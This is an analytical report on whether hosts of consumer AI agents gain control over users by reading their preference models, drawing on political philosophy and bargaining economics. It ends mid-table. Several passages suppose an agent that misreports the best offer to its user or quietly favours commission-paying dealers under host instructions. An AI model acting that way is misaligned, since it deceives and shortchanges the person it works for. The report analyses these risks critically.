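# Central visibility into personal agents' preference models: does it enable new forms of control?

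## Personal agents, preference models and who can read them

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, for example by searching, negotiating or buying. Most run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to a web browser, a mailbox and a means of payment. To act well, an agent needs a *preference model*, which is whatever it stores or infers about what its user wants, would trade and would refuse. The *host* is the company or other body whose machines run the agent or its preference model.

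In the autumn of 2026, large companies began to sell such agents to the general public. Meta released Muse in September and, according to its *Introducing Muse* (2026), built it to work for billions of people. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented a range of "always-on agents", and Google's Gemini assistant now also carries out tasks. A host that can read the preference models of many users has *central visibility*. The worry is that this gives the host power over the prices people pay, the options they see and the services they can get, and that anyone who buys the models, demands them by law or steals them could gain the same power. Lenders, data brokers and governments have long kept files on people. Files that show the terms on which a person would give in when bargaining are rarer, and how much difference they make is an open question.

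### Selling a car through an agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to sell their old hatchback. (Meta gives selling a car for more money as an example of what Muse can do.) The agent has to know the lowest price the seller would accept, say $400. A buyer turns up who would pay up to $1,000. Each figure is a *limit price*, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. Economists call this a reservation price or, for buyers, willingness to pay. A *counterparty* is the person, firm or agent on the other side of a bargain, so the buyer and seller are each other's counterparties.

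Any price between $400 and $1,000 leaves both of them better off than no sale. The gain from the trade, or *surplus*, is the buyer's limit price minus the seller's, here $600, and the price determines how they split it. At $700 each side gains $300. At $950 the seller gains $550 and the buyer $50, and at $450 those gains are reversed. The total is $600 whatever the price, so once the two have found each other, they are bargaining only over how to split it. People therefore seldom open a negotiation by stating their limit.

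An agent that knows only the seller's limit price will serve the seller poorly. The seller may have rent due on Friday and prefer $450 in cash today to $550 next week. They may accept less from a buyer who collects the car, or refuse at any price to give out their home address or take payment in instalments. Without these facts, the agent will either keep asking the seller what to do or agree to a deal the seller hates, so a more useful agent generally needs a fuller model of the seller's preferences.

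The facts also depend on one another, so a preference model can reveal a limit price that it doesn't contain. The seller's limit is $400 because the rent is due; with a month to spare it might be $600. Someone who read the landlord's last email could come close to guessing the limit without ever seeing it.

### What a preference model consists of

The simplest preference model is a written profile. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes a text file, often named soul.md, that is central to many agents and sets out what the agent should value and what it must not do without asking. Gemini users can save similar instructions, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Users can open and read all of a profile like this.

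Stored memories are notes that the system itself makes during conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a summary page where users can review and correct what it remembers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures for the new system, which show "preference adherence", roughly how well the answers follow the user's preferences, rising from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. So models of this kind are improving fast but are still often wrong.

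The full chat history holds far more than the notes. Users can reread their own chats, but they cannot easily tell what the system infers from them. Google generates "personalised insights" from past Gemini chats. ChatGPT may list sources, such as an old chat or a connected email, below a personalised answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may omit some factors that shaped the answer.

Personal agents can also draw on a user's other accounts. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse needs to connect to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps to do its work, and Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that both Muse and dots can reach emails, logins and calendar events. An agent can build a preference model on demand from a mailbox, which includes the landlord's email. According to an OpenAI help page quoted in a guide by Digital Applied (2026), ChatGPT "may create an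 indexed copy" of what it finds in a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive account. A host can also add data from its other businesses. For Meta AI, a chatbot separate from Muse, Meta uses people's age, gender and interests, and infers those interests partly from the ads they have looked at.

Finally, preferences can end up in learned weights, the numbers inside a language model that training adjusts. OpenAI may train on chats and saved memories if the user has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on. No user can open the weights and find the line about the car, and engineers can search them only crudely. Today's products generally use the same weights for millions of people, so the weights are a poor record of any one person. They would be a better record if a company tuned a separate model for each user.

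A preference model is easiest to inspect where it contains the least information. A seller who reads an agent's memory summary and finds nothing about money has learned little about what the agent could infer from two years of chats and a bank feed.

### Krier's proposal: bargaining over noise, traffic and fumes

The most ambitious case for letting agents know so much about people comes from Seb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It starts from externalities, the costs that one person's activity imposes on others, such as the noise of a leaf blower or the fumes of a truck. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle such conflicts privately, with one paying the other. In practice, it costs too much to find everyone affected,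 negotiate with them and enforce the result. Krier blames these obstacles, which economists call transaction costs, for society's reliance on blunt bans and political fights.

Krier argues that agents could bring the costs close to zero. Over many conversations, an agent would learn that its user tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or would share a car to work if the detour added less than ten minutes. It would then turn this knowledge into terms that other agents can read. In his main example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma posts a high price for diesel trucks entering the street, and a delivery truck's agent calculates at once whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to clear the way. As in the car sale, but with more people involved, each side has a limit price. The residents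 have a minimum they would accept for putting up with the fumes, the delivery firm has a maximum it would pay for the shortcut, and a deal is possible whenever the firm's maximum is higher than the residents' minimum.

Krier recognizes that all this requires an intimate record of the user. He wants users to have "complete privacy and control" over the "cognitive profile" that their agent builds up, and he thinks the privacy problems can be solved. He names two tools, zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true, for instance that a bidder has enough money, without revealing anything else. Differential privacy adds noise to set a mathematical bound on how much an output can reveal about a private input.

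Both tools limit what other people learn from the messages an agent sends, but neither hides the preference model from the machine the agent runs on. Some computer has to hold the asthma diagnosis to calculate the price, and if that computer belongs to a host, the host can read the diagnosis unless some further protection prevents it. Krier's tools therefore protect much better against nosy neighbours and delivery firms than against central visibility.

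In one of Krier's other examples, a health insurer's agent looks at a customer's eating habits, projects what the diet will cost and offers a discount on the premium if the customer lets their own agent discourage sugary purchases. The customer consents to the insurer's agent reading part of their preference model and gets the discount in return. In another, homeowners facing a property developer each privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single offer. Krier doesn't say who would run that software, but whoever does would have every household's minimum.

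Krier concedes that cheap bargaining would not by itself be fair. A poor farmer who needs cash now, he writes, might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. The car seller with rent due on Friday is in the same position. Such people benefit when their own agent knows how badly they need the money, but can be hurt if the other side knows. Krier expects competition to weed out agents that do not serve their users, though he calls designing an agent that is aligned with its user, and showing that it is, "the hardest part".

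### Agents on loan and agents of one's own

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, also start from falling transaction costs and ask how firms will respond. They think much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, draws on comments from the researchers to explain the two types. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform where the deal takes place, like the shoes a bowling alley rents out. It is ready to use, suits the platform, and can draw on features and data that the platform keeps from outsiders. But it may favour the platform's interests, for instance by never showing a competitor's product that would suit the customer better. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, who sets it up and takes it from one marketplace to the next.

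In this report, a *platform agent* is one that users borrow, like bowling shoes, from a platform company that controls it and whose business interests shape it. A *user-controlled agent* answers only to its user, who decides where it runs and who can read its data. Someone who borrows an agent at each of five shops leaves a partial preference model with five companies, each of which has something to sell. If they bring their own agent instead, it gathers their preferences in a single, much fuller model. That model leaves them better off if they really control it, but worse off if it sits on the machines of a company that can read it.

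Muse, dots and Gemini fit neither type well. They work across many sites and apps, as a brought agent does, but their makers have businesses of their own and decide where the agents run. Two open-source projects, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, come closer to user control because, according to MK, people run them on their own hardware or on a cheap rented server. Even then, unless the language model runs there too, each request passes through the computers of the company that supplies the model.

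Marketplaces can also turn away agents that users bring. LaMontagne reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, after allegations that it had entered the site without Amazon's permission. Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Peyman Shahidi told LaMontagne that it is technically feasible for either platform agents or user-brought agents to become the norm, and that firms and regulators will determine which does through the access they grant or protect.

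### Who might read the model

Four parties might see some part of the car seller's preference model. The host sees the most. Unless a technical measure prevents it, the host can read the $400, the note about the rent and the landlord's email, and it can do the same for every other seller it serves. The counterparty sees only what the seller's agent writes and does, though the agent may reveal more than its user would like. The marketplace operator sees the listing, any messages and offers that pass through the site and perhaps the final price, for this sale and thousands like it. The state normally sees nothing until it asks, but it can make a legal demand of any of the other three. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), for example, lists any "enforceable governmental request" among the company's grounds for processing what Gemini holds.

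One company can occupy several of these positions. Meta hosts Muse and also runs Facebook Marketplace, where people sell used cars. OpenAI hosts dots for private users, and its *ChatGPT* help index has an entry for businesses that want to set up an agent to answer customers' questions. Answering questions is different from haggling, but if a car dealer's buying agent and the private seller's dot both ran at OpenAI, the company would have both the $1,000 and the $400 on its machines. It could then work out the whole surplus, even though neither side had told the other anything.

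### What Muse, dots and Gemini keep

What follows rests largely on the companies' own descriptions, which are statements of policy and design and not the results of an audit.

All three agents run on their makers' computers. Muse runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine, a walled-off section of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one. This machine also stores the user's data and the passwords for connected services. Muse can use the passwords but can't read them. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each dot also gets its own cloud computer. Gemini uses a remote browser, which stores the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. It also uses a remote computer, where it saves code and text files about its tasks. Google acknowledges that these files can include sensitive information from the user's other apps.

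Giving each user a separate machine keeps one person's agent away from another's, but it does not by itself keep the host out. Meta came close to saying so in September, when it promised a "Confidential VM" for later in the year that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it." The version it launched did not have this encryption.

Users can see a fair amount of what their agents remember and do. Gemini users can open a memory summary, or ask "What do you know about me?", and then add, correct or delete entries. Meta gives Muse users a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do, and lets them tell it to forget particular things. The safeguards for dots focus on action. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules for what a dot may do and a separate check before it acts.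 Rules and audit trails are useful safeguards against an agent that does something foolish. The seller can use them to see that the agent wrote to six buyers on Tuesday, but not what it has concluded about how badly the seller needs the money.

Deletion is less complete. People set up their dots through ChatGPT, and OpenAI explains that deleting ChatGPT's memory summary does not delete the past chats behind it. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again also leaves the original source in place. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, and users can delete it sooner. But human reviewers read a subset of chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes the originals. After a user deletes an email in Gmail, Gemini may keep using what it learned from that email for some days.

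The companies also differ on whether a user can have the agent without contributing to training. Meta can by default train on the queries people put to its models, Axios found, but Muse users can switch this off. Gemini's remote browser and computer, however, work only while a setting called "Keep activity" is on, and that setting also allows Google to train its models on the user's activity. With the setting off, connected apps such as Gmail become unavailable, and Google still keeps chats for 72 hours.

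The promises about advertising are firmer. Muse does not share conversations or the contents of a user's machine with Meta's advertising systems, and Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users if that changes. But a preference model can be worth money even without ads, for instance to a company that earns something on each purchase. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring commerce as a source of revenue for Muse. In its launch statement, Meta made no promise about Facebook Marketplace like the one it made about advertising.

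Counterparties will learn some of the preference model in any case, because an agent has to share information to book a table or sell a car. Gemini shares whatever information a task requires, which may include a name, an address or something the user finds sensitive. Google advises users to supervise it closely because it can make mistakes, such as unexpectedly buying things or sharing their data with third parties.

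## When does seeing someone's preferences amount to controlling them?

A host that stores the landlord's email can work out why the car seller would settle for $400. Whether this knowledge gives the host power over the seller depends on several other facts, which are easy to confuse with one another.

The seller's sister also knows about the rent, but she isn't buying a car and doesn't write the seller's messages, so her knowledge doesn't affect the price. A host can affect it by changing the instructions of the agent that drafts every reply, for instance so that the agent accepts the first offer above $400. Many hosts may never try this, even though they can. It also matters who could stop or penalize a host that did. A host is accountable if regulators can inspect its machines, users can sue and customers can leave, but without such checks it can act freely. Having information, being able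 to act on it, acting on it and being able to act without accountability are therefore four different things, and proof of one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Control* here means the ability to change what others do or get, reliably and on purpose. A dealer who once guesses correctly that a seller is desperate doesn't have control, nor does a host whose software fault loses someone a sale. A host that can instruct the agent has control even if it never does so. Control can be legitimate. A court that orders a buyer to pay controls what the seller gets, but the judge has to give reasons and a higher court can overturn the order.

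### Pettit's doorkeeper

In political philosophy, *domination* means being subject to another's unaccountable power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. Philip Pettit, who has done much to revive the idea, traces it to the republican thinkers of ancient Rome.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, contrasts republican freedom with two rival accounts. Thomas Hobbes held that people are unfree only when something blocks the option they prefer. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that, on such a view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. For Berlin, freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through, and other people close doors by interfering. Pettit adds that even when all the doors are open, if a doorkeeper can shut them at will, people walk through only because the doorkeeper lets them. He calls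 this "standby" control. The Roman slave of a kindly master lived under it, and so does an employee whose boss can fire them at will.

For Pettit, interference can mean removing an option, replacing it with a costlier one or misrepresenting it. Not every use of a limit price fits that description. Suppose a dealer who would otherwise have paid $700 learns of the seller's $400 limit, offers $450 and stands firm. Calling this interference would stretch Pettit's terms, because the seller can still refuse and look elsewhere. Some of what people fear from central visibility is just a worse price of this kind. But if the seller's own agent reports $450 as the best offer when someone has offered $700, it misrepresents the seller's options. Both cases leave the seller $250 worse off, and both are control if the other side can do them reliably, but only the false report is plainly interference.

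The degree of domination depends partly on how lasting the power is and how difficult or dangerous it would be for its holder to use. *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit 2002) treats power as arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests that the people affected avow, or would readily avow. An effective regulator might force a host to do this, but the host's own good nature does not. The same article ranks domination without interference as worse than interference without domination, such as the restrictions of a fair law. On that ranking, a law that made every agent wait a day before a large purchase would threaten users' freedom less than a friendly host with unchecked power.

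Several writers have applied the idea to privacy. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, uses it to cover a case that other theories struggle with, in which people don't know they have lost their privacy and nobody uses the information. In an interview, Biały and Skinner's *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, the historian Quentin Skinner says social media companies hold a "silent power" because they gather information about people's beliefs and preferences for undisclosed purposes. Skinner thinks the companies' reply that they will never use the information against anyone's interests misses the point, since they remain free to use it however they choose.

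But the sister's knowledge of the rent is hardly domination. Knowledge gives someone a power to interfere only if they can use it, for example to blackmail a person, refuse them a service or write their agent's messages.

### Does unused power do any harm?

Someone who takes freedom to be the absence of interference can reply that the host's unused power is a risk to insure against, not a wrong in itself. If the host never tampers with the preference model, the car sells for the same price and the seller's life is unchanged. If there is a 1% chance that the host will cost the seller $200, the expected loss is $2, which may be a fair price for a good agent.

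The republican ideal of freedom may also be too demanding. In Marshall and Skinner's interview, Skinner suggests that Hobbes rejected this older idea of freedom partly because the state would have to do too much to protect everyone from depending on others' goodwill. The objection has some force, since neighbours, doctors and spouses all have some power to hurt people, and no law could remove all of it.

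The two views are closer in practice than they sound, because no user can check that 1%, and it could change with a new owner or a bad quarter. They differ on what would count as a remedy. A long clean record and a believable promise from the company would mostly satisfy someone who thinks in terms of risk, but would do little to satisfy Pettit, who wants something in place that would stop the company if it changed its mind.

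### Watching that changes behaviour

Power can also affect people before anyone uses it. In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, with cells arranged in a ring around an inspection tower. Inmates could not tell whether they were being watched, so they had reason to behave at all times as if they were. The French philosopher Michel Foucault, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), took the design as a model of how modern institutions work. Inmates who might be watched begin to police themselves, so the design works even when the tower is empty.

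Skinner similarly argues that people who know intelligence services are conducting surveillance, but don't know what might happen to them, are likely to keep quiet. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for one in traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks made mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency front-page news. Visits had been rising before the leaks, but then dropped abruptly and kept declining.

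That is suggestive, but the study counted page views rather than people, so it can't show who stayed away or why. Public interest in terrorism also rises and falls for other reasons. And the study concerned a government with the power to arrest people, who may fear a shopping assistant much less. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) observe in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that commercial tracking now meets with "widespread complacency".

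A panopticon works only on people who know about it. Users who suspect that a host reads their preference models may hold things back from their agents, which then serve them less well. The host learns more from users who suspect nothing, because they don't change their behaviour. Chilling effects are therefore a poor measure of how much power a host has. They can also be unintended, in which case they aren't control in the sense used here. Bentham's tower was meant to make prisoners behave, but a government whose surveillance scares people away from an encyclopedia may not have intended that effect.

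### The host that never looks, the butler and the sealed model

A host that could read every preference model on its machines, but never does, has no information from them yet but could get it within hours. If it also runs the agents, it has standby control over all its users, and it dominates them to the extent that nothing would deter it from changing its policy. A backup company that stored the same files but had no part in the agents' work would have less power, because it could leak a secret but not alter the terms of a sale.

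A butler of thirty years may know more about an employer than any host knows about a user, including the employer's debts, quarrels and the price they would accept for the house. If information alone mattered, the butler would be more dangerous than the host. But the employer doesn't live by the butler's permission, because the employer can dismiss the butler, who would struggle to find another post after a betrayal. This power to dismiss matters more than the butler's loyalty, since Pettit's kindly master also means well yet still dominates the slave. A user can cancel a subscription, but the host has millions of other customers, and the user would lose an agent that took years to get to know them.

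Suppose protected hardware prevents anyone at the host from reading the preference model, but the host still writes the agent's instructions. It tells the agent to favour dealers that pay a commission and to accept any offer from them that is at least 10% above the user's limit. The agent applies this rule to the protected model and sells the car for $440. The host has controlled the sale without ever learning the user's $400 limit. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this kind of control, so users also need to know whose instructions their agent follows.

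### Krier's insurer

Krier's insurer, which offers customers a discount for eating less sugar, is harder to classify. It has information about the customer's diet, acts on it and intends to change what the customer eats, all with the customer's consent.

Pettit distinguishes an offer that someone can refuse, which adds an option, from a penalty, which replaces an option with a worse one. He also holds that a hindrance reduces someone's freedom only if they do not control it. Someone who gives a friend the key to their drinks cabinet, and can have it back a day after asking, still controls their own drinking. So the insurer's deal does not reduce the customer's freedom if they can end it at any time and go back to the old premium.

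But the insurer may not be able to keep offering the old premium. Suppose it has ten customers. Five have healthy diets and will cost it $200 a month each, and the other five will cost $400 each. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $300 to break even. Now it offers a $200 premium to anyone whose data show a healthy diet. Four of the healthy customers accept, but the fifth would rather keep their diet private. The six people left on the ordinary plan cost an average of $367 each, so the fifth customer now has to pay $67 more a month to keep the same privacy. The discount now penalizes people who refuse it, even though the insurer hasn't forced anyone to share data. Requiring consent wouldn't prevent this, because the fifth customer never consented to anything, but rules against pricing by diet could.

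A commenter on the Cosmos Institute blog, where the essay appeared, objected that many of Krier's examples assume a free flow of data that doesn't exist today. The commenter suggested reversing the insurance example, so that the insurer has access to the customer's diet and exercise data. Though the comment doesn't say so, customers would then have nothing left to trade for a discount. Krier's own version is similar, since his insurer's agent looks at the customer's eating habits before it makes an offer. Whether that access amounts to control depends on whether the customer could have refused it.

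### The worry as an argument

With these distinctions in place, the worry about central visibility can take the form of five premises:

1. An agent needs a rich preference model to be useful.
2. By default, the host can read that model.
3. Reading it allows the host, or the companies that pay it, to change prices, choices or access to the user's disadvantage.
4. This differs in kind from what existing data already allow.
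5. Neither switching to another host nor the law reliably prevents it.

If all five are true, central visibility gives hosts a new form of control, and one for which they largely don't have to answer.

The agents now on sale are good evidence for the claims that useful agents need rich models and that hosts can read those models by default, except when people run an agent entirely on their own hardware. The claim about outcomes needs evidence on prices and on how agents steer choices. If the claim of a difference in kind were false, the worry would remain but would not be new, and laws written for credit files and data brokers might be enough to address it. The last premise separates control from domination, since a host that can hurt its users but would face serious consequences for doing so is much less free to act as it likes.

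People disagree most about whether users can leave. Krier, who relies on competition to weed out disloyal agents, expects switching costs close to zero and network effects far weaker than those of social media. *Surveillance Capitalism or Information Republic?* argues that people already have little choice but to submit to surveillance, on terms that corporations set unchecked. Krier's mechanism also depends on users noticing when an agent is disloyal. Someone whose agent sells the car for $440 sees a price above their minimum, and may never find out that a buyer would have paid $700.

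### The case against platform agents

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar make the fullest case. They ask whom an intermediary between two parties represents, whose interests it advances and how far it shapes the parties' dealings. A lawyer should represent one side and serve that side's interests. In their account, today's large platforms switch between sides, take value from both and decide what the two can do. eBay, for instance, blocks its users' attempts to exchange contact details.

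They expect platform agents to strengthen this position. Existing systems predict behaviour from statistics on billions of people and do little harm to any one person; very few people click on targeted ads. An agent would know its user "like a close friend", and a company with its own interests could use that knowledge to manipulate the user much more effectively. It could favour products from firms that share revenue with it. Users who leave their errands to the agent would check less themselves, so they would be less likely to notice. As the agent accumulated knowledge over the years, it would become more useful and harder to leave. The company could also build rules into the agent that block unwanted behaviour in advance, without anyone reading a preference model.

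These are forecasts, since *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* is a position paper and reports no experiment in which an agent manipulated anyone. Its account of why platform companies will dominate is better supported, because they already have the users, the data and billions in AI investment to recoup.

Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections. One is that agents might never become reliable enough for mass use. That was a reasonable doubt in early 2025, but companies now sell agents to the general public. Another is that shops and news sites might shut out platform agents. Some are trying to, but bans like Resy's affect user-controlled agents just as much. People might also prefer a platform's agent for its convenience and security, as hundreds of millions already prefer platform chatbots to the alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues reply that platform agents and user-controlled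 ones lie on a spectrum, and that society should move as far towards user control as is feasible. This leaves open how much convenience or security people should give up for that control.

Other objections concern the remedy. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user, the companies that build user-controlled agents will have the same profit motive, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents make the task easier than before, because they can work across rival services without everyone having to move at once. They accept that user-controlled agents would not prevent fraud or collusion between agents, and say the aim is only to address the harms of platform agents. They still call user-controlled agents a "pareto improvement" on the default, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. That claim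 is too strong, because platform companies would lose revenue and they describe a decentralised economy of agents as riskier to run.

### What would count as new

The contrast between statistics and a close friend is vivid but hard to check. Four more specific tests make it easier to confirm or refute the claim that the difference is one of kind.

The preference model should cover what people want and the limits of what they would accept, as well as what they have done. A receipt for $300 tyres shows that the buyer was willing to pay at least $300, but not whether their limit was $310 or $600. The model meets this condition if someone who reads it can predict limits much better than someone who has only receipts. If the two do about equally well, a host knows little that a data broker doesn't.

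Whoever hosts a person's preference model could probably use it to predict how that person would respond to hypothetical offers. A shop that wants to know whether a customer would pay $20 more normally has to charge the higher price and risk losing the sale. A host could test a thousand prices on the model in a minute without the customer knowing. This is useful to the host only if the predictions match what people go on to do, and OpenAI's figures suggest that its memory system still often gets preferences wrong.

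For seeing preferences to amount to control, the holder should also act for the user. A credit bureau keeps a file on a borrower but doesn't fill in the loan application. An agent's host can both keep the file and act for the user, so it can use what it knows through an agent the user trusts. Proof that a host's commercial interests never influence the agent's instructions would count against the claim that seeing preferences gives the host control.

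Finally, the model should work at the moment of decision, and recent details, such as rent due on Friday, should lead to different results than last month's data would. Speed alone is not new, since lenders already check a credit score when someone applies for a loan, and online advertisers bid for a person's attention in a fraction of a second.

An estate agent can pass all four tests for one client, and so could the butler. Central visibility enables a new form of control only if systems under one host pass the tests for millions of people at once.

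## Bargaining with someone who knows your limit

If the hatchback's buyer and seller know each other's limits, $1,000 and $400, and neither has any other advantage, the obvious price is the midpoint, $700. The mathematician John Nash derived this even split in 1950 from a few conditions for a reasonable bargain, such as equal shares for people in the same position.

Suppose the seller learns the buyer's limit while the buyer learns nothing in return. The seller asks for $999 and declares the price final. The buyer gains $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so a buyer who cares only about money accepts. The seller's knowledge of the limit has cost the buyer $299. Similarly, a dealer who learns that the seller would take $400 can offer $401.

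Most real bargains don't end so badly, because the result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the seller can commit to the offer. If the buyer offers $700 and threatens to leave, a seller who needs money soon would rather gain $300 than nothing, and a buyer who suspects this can hold out for the lower price. Agents may make commitment easier, since a seller can tell an agent to refuse anything below $999 and then stop responding to it.

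The seller must also have no rival. If someone else offers a similar hatchback for $550, the buyer won't pay $999, even if the seller knows their limit. In slides from 2025, Shahidi and colleagues ask whether shoppers who use a platform's agent would want Walmart to know how much they are willing to pay. They also predict that tireless comparison shopping by agents "might defeat most price discrimination schemes", which try to charge people different prices for the same thing.

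The knowledge must also be one-sided. A buyer who knows about the $400 can hold out for $700, knowing that price would suit the seller very well. Central visibility makes one-sided knowledge more likely, because a host that sells or uses what it reads has no reason to tell users the other side's limit.

### One seller and many buyers

Most shops set prices and don't haggle. Economists often study a seller with no rivals and no costs who faces many buyers, each wanting one unit. The buyers' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $1,000.

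At a price *p*, the share of buyers who buy is 1 − *p*, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) per buyer in the market. This is highest at a price of 1/2, where the seller earns 1/4. The half who buy have an average limit of 3/4, so they gain 1/4 each, or 1/8 averaged over the whole market. The other half go without, although supplying them would cost nothing. Their average limit is 1/4, so the lost gain is also 1/8 averaged over the whole market.

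A seller who knows each buyer's limit can charge exactly that amount. Everyone still buys, and total gains rise by a third, from 3/8 to 1/2, but the seller gets all of them and the buyers get nothing. Someone who looks only at the total would call this an improvement.

### The power to sort buyers

Sellers usually have partial information about what a buyer will pay. They may know which group the buyer belongs to, and a platform or data company often defines the groups. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out every outcome that such grouping can produce. Buyers can't lose from trading, the seller can't earn less than it would from the best single price, and their combined gains can't exceed the total available from trade. Every combination within these bounds is possible, and together they form a triangle on a graph of the seller's gains against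 the buyers'.

In the example with limits from 0 to 1, whoever sorts the buyers can therefore leave them with anything from 0 to 1/4. Sorting can at most double what buyers get under a single price, and it can do this without reducing the seller's profit. It can also leave buyers with nothing, even when the seller earns no more than under a single price.

An example with six buyers shows how sorting can help. Two would pay $100, two $200 and two $300, and the seller again has no costs. At the best single price, $200, four people buy, the seller earns $800 and the buyers gain $200 in total. An intermediary that knows all six limits then puts both $100 buyers, one $200 buyer and one $300 buyer in group A, and the other $200 and $300 buyers in group B. It tells the seller only who is in which group.

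In group A the seller earns $400 whether it charges $100 or $200, so it has no reason to prefer the higher price. (With slightly fewer high-limit buyers in the group, it would strictly prefer $100.) In group B the best price is $200, which also earns $400. If the seller charges $100 in group A, all six buyers now buy. The seller still earns $800, but the buyers gain $400, twice as much as before. If the intermediary had revealed every limit, the seller would have taken all $1,200.

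To do this the intermediary needs to know everybody's limit, so a host with central visibility would be as well placed to exploit buyers as to help them. In an earlier version of the work, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) imagine an internet company with data on many consumers' limits. If it sells the data to producers, it has an incentive to sell as much as possible. It might instead release the data in the way that is best for consumers, perhaps under regulatory pressure. Even then, consumers would have a reason to mislead the company. In the example, one $300 buyer pays $100 and the other pays $200 by chance, and both would like to appear to have a lower limit.

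Later work has refined this result. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) finds that one price per group is enough for almost all of the outcomes, though a few may require random prices within a group. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, points out that sorting buyers to their benefit requires knowing how limits are distributed in that market, which a regulator who writes one rule for many markets rarely knows. A host with millions of preference models might know this far better than the regulator.

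### What secrecy costs

Keeping limits private has a drawback too, because it makes some good deals fail. Suppose the buyer's and the seller's limits are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1,000, and each side knows only its own. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure for such cases, in which both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, they don't trade.

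The seller has a reason to ask for more than their limit, and the buyer has a reason to offer less than theirs. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the seller asks for two thirds of their limit plus $250, and the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus $83. The hatchback still sells for $633, because the seller asks for $517 and the buyer offers $750. But if the seller's limit were $500 and the buyer's $700, the seller would ask for $583, the buyer would offer $550, and they would miss a deal that would have left them $200 better off between them.

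Under these rules a sale happens only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $250. That rules out the least valuable 44% of worthwhile deals. On average a pair gains $141 out of a possible $167, or about 84%.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better in this example. They also proved that, more generally, if the two limits are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no voluntary procedure can make every worthwhile deal happen unless an outsider puts in money. People with generous limits will admit to them only if they gain by doing so, and rewarding everyone for honesty costs more than the deals are worth. In the example, the outsider would have to contribute $167 per pair, which is as much as the average pair could gain from trade.

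How much this matters depends on the market. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that private information tends to destroy a large share of the gains from trade only when those gains are small, and that the loss per trader shrinks towards zero in markets with many traders. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility depends on an assumption about how people value money, and that two sufficiently risk-averse people can trade efficiently despite their private information.

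There is still an argument for letting somebody see both limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof applies even if both sides report to a trusted broker, because either might lie. A host that read the limits directly from two preference models would not need honest reports. It could arrange every worthwhile deal and split each gain evenly, which no procedure based on voluntary reports can do. But its users would then have a reason to mislead their own agents, and would have to trust the host to split the gains fairly.

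### Letting buyers choose what to reveal

Privacy laws often try to solve the problem by giving people control over their data. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) examines when such control helps, using the same example of limits spread evenly from 0 to 1.

If buyers can only reveal everything or nothing, as with a choice between "track" and "do not track", having that choice never helps them against a single seller. A buyer who proves that their limit is 0.3 pays 0.3 and gains nothing. If buyers stay silent, the seller may take this as a sign of a high limit and charge them 1. Everyone might then as well reveal their limit, and the seller takes all the gains from trade.

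Buyers do better if they can prove that their limit lies in a range. Suppose they can show that it is between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2, between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. Within each range, the seller earns most by charging the lowest limit, because a higher price would lose too many sales. Buyers with limits above 1/2 still pay 1/2. Almost everyone else can now buy at a price below their limit, which benefits both them and the seller without making anyone worse off.

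| What the seller knows | Seller's gain | Buyers' gain | Lost |
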